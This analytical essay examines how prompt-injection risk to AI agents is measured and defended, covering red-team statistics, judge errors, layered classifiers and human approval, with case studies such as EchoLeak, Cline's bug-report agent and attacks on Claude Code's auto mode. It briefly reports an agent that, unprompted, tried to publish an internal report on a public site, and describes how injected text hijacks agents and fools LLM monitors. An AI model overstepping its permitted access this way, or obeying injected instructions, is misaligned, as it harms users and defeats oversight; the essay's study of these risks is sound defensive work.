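In Anthropic's browser test, the agent always saw the attack. This makes the test a cleaner measure of resistance, but also harsher than ordinary browsing, where most pages contain no attack. A success rate is the probability of harm once someone has attacked, and doesn't measure how often attacks happen.

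Anthropic gives two further reasons why its July tests should be harder on the agent than real attacks. The test attacker could practise on the scenarios, whereas real attackers typically don't know how the victim has set up the agent. The test attacker also had many attempts at each scenario, while in real use each extra attempt makes it more likely that somebody notices.

In Google's test of an email assistant, the attacker doesn't know what the user and the assistant have talked about, so Google measures whether the same malicious email works across many conversations. Writing such an email is harder than tailoring one to a single conversation.

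Anthropic's argument works best for an attack on one person with an unusual set-up. It is weaker for a product with millions of users, because an attacker can open an account and rehearse the attack. CAISI's experiments also suggest that the attacker may not need to know much about the victim. Its testers developed their attacks on a random selection of office tasks and then measured them on other office tasks, where the strongest attack had the 81% success rate mentioned earlier. The attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking environments, which the testers had not designed them for.

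Attacks that work on one model can also work on others. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* covers the Gray Swan contest, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attack attempts. Some families of attacks worked across many scenarios and models. Attacks that had succeeded against the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on the less resistant ones, but not the other way round. An attacker could therefore develop attacks on a resistant model and then use them against a less resistant one.

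An attacker is less likely to be detected if he spreads his attempts across many users. Suppose a malicious email succeeds once in 1,000 tries and he sends one to each of 5,000 users. Each user sees a single odd message and faces a 0.1% risk. If the outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one user loses data is over 99%, so a developer also has to consider the expected harm across all users.

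### Why a test may understate the risk

The most common reason a measured rate understates the risk in real use is that the attacks in the test are old. A fixed set, like the one in the Gray Swan benchmark, is cheap to run and lets testers try the same attacks on every model. But developers learn to block known attacks, while real attackers look for new ones. Anthropic stopped reporting an earlier Gray Swan benchmark in 2026 because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. By then, a good score gave little evidence that a new model could resist a new attack.

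Many defences that looked strong against fixed attacks have failed against attackers who adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which got past most of them more than 90% of the time. For most of the 12, the attack success rates originally reported were near zero.

Opus 5 is a more recent example. In July, 0.56% of attempts in the coding test succeeded. Gray Swan had tuned the attacker on earlier models before using it on Opus 5, which Anthropic counts as adaptive even though the attacker had adapted to other models. By September, a stronger attacker that had trained on the test scenarios had reached 90.93% in a coding test against the same model. A developer who had taken 0.56% as the most an attacker could achieve would have been badly wrong within two months.

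Anthropic also ran a live bug bounty for earlier models, paying outsiders to attack the latest one directly, to find out what determined people could do to it. Anthropic was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when the model came out, so the system card published with it had no bounty results.

A large collection of attacks can also give false confidence. In the experiment described earlier, the larger of two collections produced the weaker defence. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), who report the experiment in *PIPETTE*, tried to measure how many different tricks each collection contained.

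They had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They built a catalogue of basic strategies from these descriptions and updated it at regular intervals as the attack tool ran. At each stage, they scored, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely), how well the catalogue explained a separate set of attacks that neither tool had produced.

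A tool's score should keep rising as long as it discovers new strategies. The score of the tool with the smaller collection levelled off at about 0.20 on one model and 0.35 on the other. The score of the tool with the larger collection stayed flat or fell after the first two of nine stages. Both tools kept finding attacks that worked, but most were old strategies in new words. When He and colleagues rewarded a tool for finding new strategies, its score reached about 0.60 and 0.77.

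The researchers do not claim that repetition fully explains why the larger collection gave the weaker defence. A language model did the scoring, and Help Net Security points out that nobody has checked its scores against human judgement. Still, when a company advertises a test with thousands of attacks, the finding is a good reason to ask how many distinct techniques the test covered.

He and colleagues' tests of their own defence show the value of using both fixed and adaptive attacks. Fixed attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against agents trained with the defence. Attackers who could revise an attack around 250 times succeeded in up to 10% of tasks. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, and He and colleagues deliberately chose difficult ones for the second, so not all of the gap is due to adaptation. The adaptive attackers also ran on a small model, and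 a stronger one might have succeeded more often.

### Errors by automated judges

Someone also has to decide whether each attack succeeded. With thousands of runs, testers usually leave this to a classifier or another language model, and its mistakes go straight into the rate. Chouldechova and colleagues express the effect in a formula. If *s* is the true success rate, the measured rate will on average be

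t × s + f × (1 − s)

where *t* is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and *f* is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes.

In their example, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge is right 80% of the time on each. On the first system, the judge recognises 76% of the successful attacks and counts 16% of the failed ones as successes, so the measured rate is 46%. On the second, those figures are 90% and 30%, and the measured rate is 60%. The second system looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on it. Knowing a judge's overall accuracy is therefore not enough to correct a comparison between systems.

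False alarms matter most when real successes are rare, as they now are for the best agents. If the true rate is 0.5%, and the judge recognises 90% of successes but counts 1% of failures as successes, the measured rate will be about 1.4%, almost three times the true rate. Repeated attempts make this worse if testers count a scenario as breached after a single positive verdict. With 200 attempts per scenario, the same judge would report a breach in 87% of scenarios where no attack ever worked.

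*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a comparison of jailbreaks in which the method with the highest success rate had the lowest rate after a correction for false alarms. That method generated many answers and needed only one positive verdict to count as a success. The paper recommends requiring several positive verdicts for each harmful request before counting it as a success.

Judges can also err in the other direction. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with human verdicts on 596 answers to harmful requests. A classifier built for the purpose recognised 97% of the harmful answers, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless. The other three judges were general chat models, which missed 35% to 94% of the harmful answers. These models were small and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so better judges surely exist. But the same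 answers could have produced a high or a low attack success rate depending on which judge a tester chose.

It is often easier to tell whether an attack on an agent succeeded than whether a jailbreak did, because an agent's action leaves a trace that a program can check for, such as a message to the attacker in the email assistant's outbox. Such a program rarely raises a false alarm, but it misses harm that its author didn't anticipate.

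Testers can correct false alarms by hand when there are few recorded successes. In a test the size of the Opus 5 coding test, a person could review the roughly 45 recorded successes in a day or so. Finding successes the judge missed would mean searching nearly 8,000 recorded failures.

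## Is one successful attack enough to rule out release?

For some agents, any attack success rate above zero should rule out release, because an attacker needs only one success. Single-breach reasoning applies this standard to every agent, but taken literally, it would also rule out email and online banking.

### The case for demanding zero

A developer has to protect an agent in every situation its users put it in, because an attacker needs only one where the protection is weak. An attacker also loses almost nothing when an attempt fails. If the assistant ignores his email, he can send another.

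An attacker can also reuse whatever works, since text on a public web page can reach every agent that reads the page. On his blog, in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, the programmer Simon Willison describes an attack on Microsoft's Copilot for Word that takes even less effort. Håkon Måløy found that Copilot could copy instructions hidden in one document into new documents it helped to write, and each of those could pass them on. Microsoft had 144 days to work on a fix before Måløy published. According to Willison, no fix covered the whole class of attack as of July 2026.

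Some harm is also permanent. If an attack makes an assistant send a user's resignation, she can call her chief executive and explain. But she can't take back a passport scan once a stranger has copied it, no matter how many earlier attacks failed.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Willison applies this reasoning to products meant to filter out prompt injections. Vendors tend to advertise that these products catch about 95% of attacks, but he replies that 95% is "very much a failing grade" in web application security.

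If a filter misses 5% of attacks at random, an attacker who sends 59 of them has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. If the filter instead always misses the same 5%, the attacker has to find one of those attacks, but it will then work every time until the vendor notices.

However, the grade comes from a field where attacks can be stopped completely. Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, which parameterised queries stop every time. A website that blocks only 95% of SQL injection attacks fails because its developer had a complete fix and didn't use it. Language models have no such fix for prompt injection, so a developer who waits for one may never release an agent.

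The comparison therefore shows that a high catch rate can't replace a guarantee, not that every agent without a guarantee is unfit for use. Willison doesn't claim that either. He advises users never to let one agent combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, which he calls the "lethal trifecta" in his title.

Agents have become much harder to hijack since Willison wrote this. In June 2026, he reported on a public challenge in which about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts to get a secret out of an email assistant running Opus 4.6, and nobody succeeded. He took this as a sign that the developers' training was working, but he still wouldn't recommend a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through.

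In August, Anthropic announced that none of 720 attacks had succeeded against three of its models running in the "auto mode" of Claude Code, its coding agent. In auto mode, a second model checks the agent's actions before it takes them. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, ran the test on 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. Less than three weeks later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that he claims works 80% of the time. In a few runs, the agent noticed the hostile program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the agent's attempt.

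Willison later accepted a reader's objection that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the agent never followed an attacker's instructions. It ran hostile code without detecting it. Anthropic's result of zero in 720 therefore still holds for prompt injection, but the distinction does not help a user whose computer is running the attacker's program.

### From hijack to loss

Hijacking an agent does not by itself cause a loss, which is the most direct reason not to rule out release over one successful attack. In the LLMail-Inject contest, most of the emails that got the assistant to send something still failed, because the assistant got the message or the address wrong or a safeguard flagged the email. When an attack depends on several steps, the provider can stop it at any of them.

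How much this helps depends on the remaining steps, which developers can misjudge. Cline, an open-source coding agent, used Claude Code to sort incoming bug reports. Anyone could file a report containing instructions for the agent. The sorting job had no access to the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline, which should have limited the damage. But the researcher Adnan Khan found that an attacker could get from the sorting job to those credentials through storage that the sorting and publishing jobs shared.

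Khan reported the problem, Cline didn't deal with it promptly, and an anonymous attacker published a tampered release. Willison notes that the release only installed OpenClaw, another AI agent. The attacker could have chosen something much more harmful. A list of the agent's own permissions would not have revealed this route of attack.

### The comparison with scams and fraud

People already rely on technology with imperfect security. Criminals send phishing emails and make fraudulent card payments, and browsers contain undiscovered flaws, but few people think that email, cards or browsers should be withdrawn. OpenAI treats prompt injection as a similar risk, comparing it to scams. Its long-term goal is for users to trust its agent as they would "a highly competent, security-aware colleague", and a con artist can sometimes fool such a colleague too.

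The human standard may be quite low. In a study Anthropic published in August, 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked them to approve its actions. When the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic puts the figure for auto mode at 89%. The company has an interest in this result, and people clicking through a series of requests are probably less careful than people doing the work themselves. Still, holding back an agent because attackers can fool it may leave the work to people who are easier to fool.

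The comparison with fraud is imperfect. Banks can tolerate card fraud partly because they can reverse many payments and limit the size of others, but nobody can reverse the leak of a mailbox.

The other weakness is that human victims differ from one another, while copies of a model share the same flaws. Suppose each of 10,000 people has a 1% chance of falling for a scam this year. Their outcomes are mostly independent, so about 100 of them will lose money, almost certainly between 70 and 130, and a bank can budget for those losses.

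Now suppose the same 10,000 people use copies of one agent, and there is a 1% chance that somebody will discover an attack that works on every copy this year. The expected number of victims is still 100, but there is a 99% chance of no victims and a 1% chance of 10,000.

Experience is also a poor guide in this second case, because one would expect a long run of years without losses whether the chance of disaster is 1% or zero. Rehberger warns about this in an essay that Willison discusses. He borrows the term "normalization of deviance" from Diane Vaughan, who used it for organisations that ignore safety rules, get away with it and come to see the risk as normal. The term is closely associated with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Rehberger thinks AI companies are making the same mistake when they treat the absence of a successful attack as proof of security.

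Real agents fall between these extremes. Two customers may use the same model with different software, permissions and data, and these differences can stop an attack from spreading. When Nguyen and colleagues replayed successful attacks in different coding software, most failed. But an attack like Rehberger's could work on most users of one product who have the same settings.

A developer can also fix every copy of a model with one update. When OpenAI's automated attacker found a new class of attacks on Atlas, the company trained a new version of the model to resist them and gave it to every Atlas user. Nobody can do the same for all the people who might fall for a scam. A shared weakness is therefore most dangerous when attackers can exploit it faster than the developer can find and fix it.

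### Making attacks too expensive

OpenAI also hopes to reduce the risk by raising the attacker's costs. Suppose each attempt costs him *c*, succeeds with probability *p* and brings him a gain *G* when it works. On average, an attempt pays only if

p × G > c

If attempts are free, an attack is worthwhile at any success rate *p* above zero, so one successful attack is enough to rule out release. If attempts cost something, an attacker who wants money will look elsewhere once the success rate is low enough. For example, if a stolen mailbox is worth $500 to him and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, each attempt is worth 50 cents on average, so a cost of one dollar per attempt would deter him.

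Blocked accounts or the risk of detection can hold an attacker back. In the challenge with 6,000 attempts, Google suspended the account receiving the emails because so many came in. An attacker who floods one mailbox may therefore get his target's account suspended, though he can avoid this by spreading his emails across many users.

Most attacks also have a development cost, *F*, which the attacker pays only once. If he can try the attack on *N* users, it pays when

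N × (p × G − c) > F

A large *F* protects a user whom the attacker would have to target individually. It protects users of a popular product much less, because the attacker can spread the cost over all of them. Neither formula applies to spies or to people who attack out of spite, since they may not care whether an attack makes money.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a flaw in the workplace assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, was hard to find but would have been easy to exploit. Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that researchers at Aim Security spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned. In January 2025 they found that a single email could make Copilot collect sensitive data from a company's internal files, without the recipient clicking on anything. Copilot would also hide where its instructions had come from, so the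 user couldn't trace what had happened.

In the public record of the flaw, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology rated it 7.5. The US cybersecurity agency CISA judged that attackers could automate the attack.

There is no public evidence that anyone exploited EchoLeak. Microsoft said in its disclosure that nobody had used the flaw in a real attack, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. CISA lists "Exploitation" as "none".

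Microsoft is the best of these sources because it runs the service and can search its records, but it also has an obvious interest in the answer. CISA made its entry three days after the flaw became public, so it probably relied on what Microsoft and Aim had already disclosed. Customers' silence is weak evidence because the attack was designed to leave them unaware. Microsoft's denial is probably true, but nobody outside the company has confirmed it.

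Both sides can cite this case. Microsoft kept Copilot on the market with a critical flaw, and as far as anyone knows, no customer suffered. But the repair took five months. Goldman reports that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and then found more problems in May. Criminals who discovered the flaw when Aim did could have used it against any company with Copilot until early summer. The good outcome depended on who found the flaw first, so it is weak evidence that the next flaw of this kind will also be harmless.

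### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. TechRadar's *FBI confirms it thinks North Korean hackers hit Binance* quotes the FBI's statement blaming a North Korean group, but North Korea denies involvement.

The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarises Binance's account of the attack. In June, an engineer downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a common program for installing software. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned what his job was and who his colleagues were. In September, they posed as recruiters and persuaded another employee to download a coding assignment that infected his work computer.

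On 20 October, the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more engineers' devices. On one device, they found credentials for running new software on Binance's systems. Nine days later, they used those credentials to reach the system that authorises transfers. They took most of the money in about 20 minutes, according to The Free Press Journal's *Who is TraderTraitor, The North Korean Hacking Unit*.

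Binance also said publicly that it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. If the theft was the only attack that succeeded, it stopped 57 of 58, or 98%. That is higher than the 95% that Willison called a failing grade, but Binance still suffered the largest crypto theft on record.

Only part of the loss was reversible. The issuers of some cryptocurrencies can freeze them, and Binance puts the amount frozen or intercepted at about $2.85 billion. Bitcoin has no issuer, so nobody can freeze the 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $1.4 billion, that the Free Press Journal reports the thieves hold in 19 wallets. Binance has replaced 98% of the missing assets, but dientuungdung.vn's *Binance công bố điều tra sơ bộ* points out that this is not the share it has recovered from the thieves.

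Commentators disagree about how much AI contributed to the theft. The day after it, experts quoted in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) saw no sign that the attackers had used AI. Four days later, Binance's report listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques, according to The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026).

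Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, blames employees' "vibe coding", or having an AI tool write their code. His own account gives little support for this. The engineer in June was trying to install an AI coding tool, but the malicious software was in the copy of Homebrew, and he could have picked it up while installing almost anything.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, takes nearly the opposite view in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He thinks the only new element was that the victim had AI the attackers could use. The other steps were a poisoned installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, none of which needed a model. The consultant Christian Haschek doesn't mention the tool in his remarks in The Standard's *AI could increase cyber-heists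 across the globe, experts warn firms*. He thinks one compromised laptop was enough to let the attackers use the system for authorising transfers.

Segal's reading fits the published facts best. The tool contributed to the attack by helping the attackers get from one engineer's computer to two others, one of which held the credentials they needed. But nobody has shown that the attack depended on it. The attackers had been targeting Binance since June and had already got into two employees' computers by other means, so without it they would probably have tried another route.

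It is also unclear whether anyone tricked the tool. The attackers already controlled an employee's computer and may have used the tool with his access rights, which would not be a prompt injection. Binance has promised an independent review, but for now the main evidence is the company's own preliminary report. The theft therefore doesn't prove that prompt injection has caused a multibillion-dollar loss.

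The Binance theft shows that a delay between a hijack and a loss does little good if nobody uses it to intervene. The company had nine days between the misuse of its AI tool and the theft, and it didn't stop the attackers in that time.

### When the argument is decisive

The amount of damage a successful attack can do matters most. If the worst an agent can do is put an email in the wrong folder, even an attack that works on every user is a nuisance that the developer can fix afterwards.

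A low success rate offers much less protection when the possible harm is very large or irreversible. A one-in-a-million chance at $6.3 billion is worth $6,300 per attempt, so the cost of an attempt would rarely deter an attacker. Testing can't settle the matter either, because testers would need about three million scenarios without a single breach to show with 95% confidence that attackers can breach fewer than one in a million. If an agent reads text from strangers and can move that much money on its own, one successful attack is enough to rule out release.

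A smaller harm can become a very large one if the same attack works everywhere. An attack that compromises one mailbox could, if repeated on every customer's mailbox, ruin the provider and expose millions of people who never used the product. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviours, can spread in the same way, because the user who finds it may publish it before the provider blocks them. If those behaviours include serious help with weapons of mass destruction, one such jailbreak may be enough to rule out release.

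The argument is much weaker when the harm is small or reversible, when each attempt takes the attacker time or money, or when the attack has to be tailored to each victim. For example, if an agent tidies a calendar and records every change, its user can restore whatever an attacker alters. A successful attack on such an agent is a reason to repair it, but whether to release it depends on how much harm the developer expects, how useful the agent is, and how well people would do the same work without it.

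The email assistant from the beginning is closer to the dangerous end. It holds documents that nobody can make secret again once they leak, strangers can write to it for free, and an attack that works on one copy may work on many others. These are strong reasons not to release an assistant that reads email from anyone and can send anything to anyone without asking, but much weaker reasons not to release the same model in a product that can only write drafts.

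## How much protection do further layers of defence add?

A developer who doesn't want to limit the email assistant to writing drafts can add layers of protection around the model instead. One classifier might screen incoming email for hidden instructions, another might block suspicious outgoing messages, and the user might have to approve the remaining messages before they are sent. With this approach, called defence in depth, an attack has to get past every layer to do harm. How much protection a new layer adds depends on how many attacks it misses and whether the other layers miss the same ones.

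### The arithmetic of two layers

Suppose the screen on incoming email misses 10% of attacks and the block on outgoing messages also misses 10%. If their failures are independent, the block misses 10% of the attacks that get past the screen, so 1% of all attacks get past both.

If the layers tend to miss the same attacks, more get through. For layers with miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂, the share that gets past both is

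m₁ × m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. It is 0 when the failures are independent, and 1 when both layers miss exactly the same attacks. With a correlation of 0.5, the two layers together miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. The block still misses only 10% of all attacks, but it misses 55% of those that got past the screen, which are the ones that matter.

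When each layer misses few attacks, a small correlation between the layers' misses multiplies the number of attacks that get through by a larger factor. Two independent layers that each miss 1% of attacks let through one in 10,000. If their misses have a correlation of 0.1, they let through about 11 in 10,000.

### Why layers miss the same attacks

Layers can fail together simply because some attacks are harder to catch than others. Suppose each of two layers misses 2% of crude attacks and 82% of sophisticated ones. If nine in ten attacks are crude, each layer misses 10% of all attacks, and 6.8% get past both, even if the layers fail independently within each group. If an attacker sends only sophisticated attacks, 67% get past both layers.

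Layers trained in similar ways are more likely to miss the same attacks. If a developer trains two classifiers on the same collection of attacks, a technique missing from the collection is new to both. Two models trained on much the same text are also likely to be fooled by the same lie.

Even filters from different teams can share a weakness. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with an automated attacker that had six rounds to improve each attack and learned only how often earlier versions had succeeded. Four of the defences were filters that remove injected instructions from what the agent reads, and three of these had stopped most of a fixed set of attacks. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the automated attacker succeeded against those three 46% to 54% of the time on tasks where the user lets outside content decide what the agent does, for example by asking it to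 do everything on an online to-do list. Against PIGuard, one of the three, the rate was 54% on these tasks, compared with 17% when the user had spelled out the whole task.

Only four of the 57 tasks were open-ended in this way. The attacker also targeted each filter separately, so the test doesn't show that a single attack would get past all three. But the explanation is plausible. These filters look for text that reads like an instruction, and an attack doesn't need to read like one when the user has delegated the decision.

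Layers can also miss the same attack because of how the developer divides the work between them. Anthropic once protected its models against jailbreaks with two classifiers, one for the user's request and one for the model's answer. Some jailbreaks got through because the request and the answer each looked harmless on its own. When Anthropic replaced the pair with one classifier that reads both together, successful jailbreaks by human testers fell by more than half.

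Sometimes the correlation works in the defender's favour. In the LLMail-Inject contest, the emails best at fooling the assistant were also easier for safeguards to spot. When Ma and colleagues gave their attacker more information, including scores from the PIGuard filter and the reason each attempt had failed, its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. They think it concentrated on getting past the filter and so produced attacks that were less effective at directing the agent. This is a good reason to combine layers that work in different ways, because a change that helps an attack get past one layer may make it less likely to get past another.

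### What two layers did for Claude

Anthropic's auto mode combines two different layers of defence. One classifier, a probe, screens what the agent reads, and another checks actions before the agent takes them. The second layer can stop a dangerous action whatever caused it. In one case inside Anthropic, with no attacker involved, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt.

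Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the company tried to keep attackers from manipulating the second layer, a classifier that is itself a Claude model. The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the web pages and files the agent has read, so an attacker's text in them can't reach it directly. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations either, so a hijacked agent can't use them to get an action approved.

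In July, Anthropic published results for four models with and without safeguards. The browser test used both layers, while the coding and computer-use tests used only the screen on incoming content. All the models reasoned before acting.

| Test and safeguards | Model | Attempts that succeeded, safeguards off → on | Scenarios breached, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, both layers | Opus 5 | 3.70% → 0% | 11 → 0 of 129 |
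| | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% → 0.08% | 81 → 1 of 129 |
| | Mythos 5 | 29.7% → 0% | 71 → 0 of 129 |
| | Sonnet 5 | 0.93% → 0% | 9 → 0 of 129 |
| Coding, screen only | Opus 5 | 0.56% → 0.18% | 13 → 4 of 40 |
| | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% → 2.09% | 23 → 15 of 40 |
| | Mythos 5 | 0.45% → 0.41% | 8 → 11 of 40 |
| | Sonnet 5 | 0.31% → 0.09% | 7 → 5 of 40 |
| Computer use, screen only | Opus 5 | 0.54% → 0.25% | 1 → 1 of 14 |
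| | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% → 5.11% | 7 → 8 of 14 |
| | Mythos 5 | 0.82% → 0.46% | 4 → 3 of 14 |
| | Sonnet 5 | 2.25% → 1.46% | 4 → 4 of 14 |

Of roughly 406 browser attack attempts that succeeded against Opus 4.8 without safeguards, the equivalent of one succeeded with auto mode on.

The screen alone did much less. In computer use, it reduced the share of successful attempts by 28% to 54% across all four models, but the total number of breached scenarios was 16 with or without it. The screen made attacks less reliable, but an attacker with 200 attempts per scenario could make up for that by trying again. When Opus 5 acted without reasoning first, the screen made no detectable difference in computer use. The success rate went from 0.39% to 0.43%, or one extra success in 2,800 attempts.

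In coding, attackers breached Mythos 5 in 11 scenarios with the screen on and 8 with it off. Chance could easily explain that difference, and the number of successful attempts was slightly lower with the screen on, about 33 compared with 36. So the screen probably didn't make Mythos 5 more vulnerable, but there is no sign that it helped much.

One possible reason is that the probe, at least in Claude Code, adds a warning to suspicious content rather than removing it, so the agent still has to act on the warning. A model that tends to follow hidden instructions may also tend to ignore warnings about them, and the probe and the model would then fail together. Anthropic doesn't say whether this happened with Mythos 5.

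Older results show the same limits. VentureBeat reported in February that when Opus 4.6 controlled a computer through its screen, attackers with 200 attempts breached 78.6% of scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

The block on actions may account for most of the protection seen in the table, but the browser test can't confirm this because Anthropic published no browser results with the screen alone. Customers always have at least the screen, so the benefit of turning on auto mode is the difference between one layer and two, which the table doesn't show.

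For Opus 4.8, we can still make a rough estimate by assuming that the screen stopped the same share of attacks in the browser as in coding. About 120 of the 406 successful attempts would then have got past it. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the action classifier missed 5.7% of artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of real dangerous actions by agents. If the two layers failed independently, the classifier would have missed between 7 and 21 of the 120 at those rates, but only one attempt succeeded. The classifier may have improved since those tests, or the actions in the browser test may have been easier to recognise as dangerous. Either way, there is no sign here that the two layers often failed together against these attacks.

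### Whether anyone attacked both layers

Two layers of defence can act at different points without their failures being statistically independent. Anthropic wrote in July that the two layers "fail independently" because one acts on incoming content and the other on outgoing actions, but its engineers acknowledge that an injection that hijacks the agent may then get past the action classifier too.

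Keeping the attacker's text away from the classifier also limits what it can check. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, the classifier can check that a payment fits the request, but not whether the account number came from the supplier or from an attacker. Anthropic knows about this limitation and accepts it in exchange for resistance to manipulation. For jailbreaks, Anthropic made the opposite choice and gave one classifier both halves of the conversation.

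An attacker trying to beat auto mode would look for a harmful action that resembles what the user asked for, and the published tests don't show how often such an attacker would succeed. The attacks in the coding test and September's browser test came from work on older models. Anthropic doesn't say whether the professional attackers in July's browser test worked against auto mode.

The same problem affects the test by Trajectory Labs, in which no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the attacks had been optimised against Opus 4.7. Even without auto mode, they succeeded against the newer models only 0.09% of the time on average, or about twice in 2,160 attempts. Auto mode had almost nothing to stop, so this result is very weak evidence that it works.

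The same test gives better evidence about a competitor's safeguards. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when its coding agent, Codex, had full access, and 5.83% with Codex's automatic reviewer on. So the reviewer stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Anthropic commissioned the test. OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the current figure may be different.

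The results are less encouraging when people do target a defence. Adaptive attackers got past most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, and Rehberger's attack on auto mode didn't need to persuade the agent of anything. Anthropic says that human researchers consistently find more creative attacks than automated systems do. In a convincing test of auto mode, skilled people would therefore have plenty of time to attack the product with both layers on, and the published results would show how many attacks got past each layer and how many got past both.

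Anthropic has done something close to this for its jailbreak safeguards. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts against the current version, which checks the model's internal activity as well as the conversation. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. This is much stronger evidence than a test with attacks made for something else, though it doesn't prove that no universal jailbreak exists.

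### Asking the user to confirm

A user who has to approve an agent's actions is another layer of defence, and we would expect a person to make different mistakes from a classifier. Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers allows a direct comparison, because auto mode judged the same dangerous commands the testers saw. The numbers below are calculated from Anthropic's published totals.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
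|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed the command | 6 | 110 |

If the failures had been independent, about 100 commands would have got past both the testers and auto mode. The actual number was 110, which implies a correlation of about 0.09. The two layers were close to independent, but the testers missed 86% of attacks, so they would have added almost nothing to auto mode, catching only 6 of the 116 commands it missed.

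Fatigue is part of the problem. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. Auto mode's rate stayed the same throughout.

Outside the study, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are presumably harmless, so this alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. They may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking the design, but the difference suggests that they read plans more carefully than individual commands. A developer who wants a real human check should probably ask for approval rarely, and about decisions that the user can understand.

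If an agent asks for permission too often, users find ways to stop it asking. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. A safeguard like this can protect far fewer people than tests suggest, because it is always on in the tests.

Anthropic has responded by no longer asking users to approve most actions. In August it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its apps. The coding agent goes back to asking for approval only after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Until then, a blocked agent can try something else. If the classifier missed 17% of dangerous actions and each attempt were independent, a hijacked agent would get at least one of three attempts past it 43% of the time.

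Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference is in the same direction as in the study, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. A model also graded the severity of the harm.

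Careful human review can still be useful. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems, and its engineers concede that auto mode is arguably a step back for someone who examines every action. An email assistant might ask its user to approve three or four messages a day, each to a recipient she can recognise. She may do much better than a tester who has just clicked through 50 technical commands, although we can't tell from the study how much better.

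### Finding and fixing attacks after release

Monitoring and rapid patching rarely protect the first victim, but they limit how long an attack keeps working. Suppose criminals send 1,000 malicious emails a day and 1% of them succeed, so ten users a day lose data. There will be 50 victims if the developer notices and fixes the flaw within five days, but about 1,500 if it takes five months, as fixing EchoLeak did.

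Monitoring helps most when an attack spreads slowly and each victim loses little, and much less when the damage is quick and concentrated. The Binance thieves moved most of the stolen cryptocurrency in about 20 minutes, so monitoring could have helped only before that.

A patch is also more valuable if it stops related attacks as well as the one that prompted it. Anthropic tested this with Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared with Anthropic some that the action classifier had missed. After Anthropic improved the classifier, Apollo tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but it missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Because a patch can make a classifier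 miss attacks it used to catch, a developer should rerun old tests after every patch.

If the monitor is a language model, attackers may be able to fool it too. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, asked GPT-4o-mini to review security logs, which contain text that attackers can write. Attacks succeeded 26.6% of the time on average with no defence and 11.8% with the best one. But more defences did not always help. When the model had to label each entry, marking the log text as untrusted cut the success rate of one family of attacks from 68% to 15%. Also restricting what the model could answer raised the rate to 33%, an increase larger than the margin of error.

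### What filtering costs

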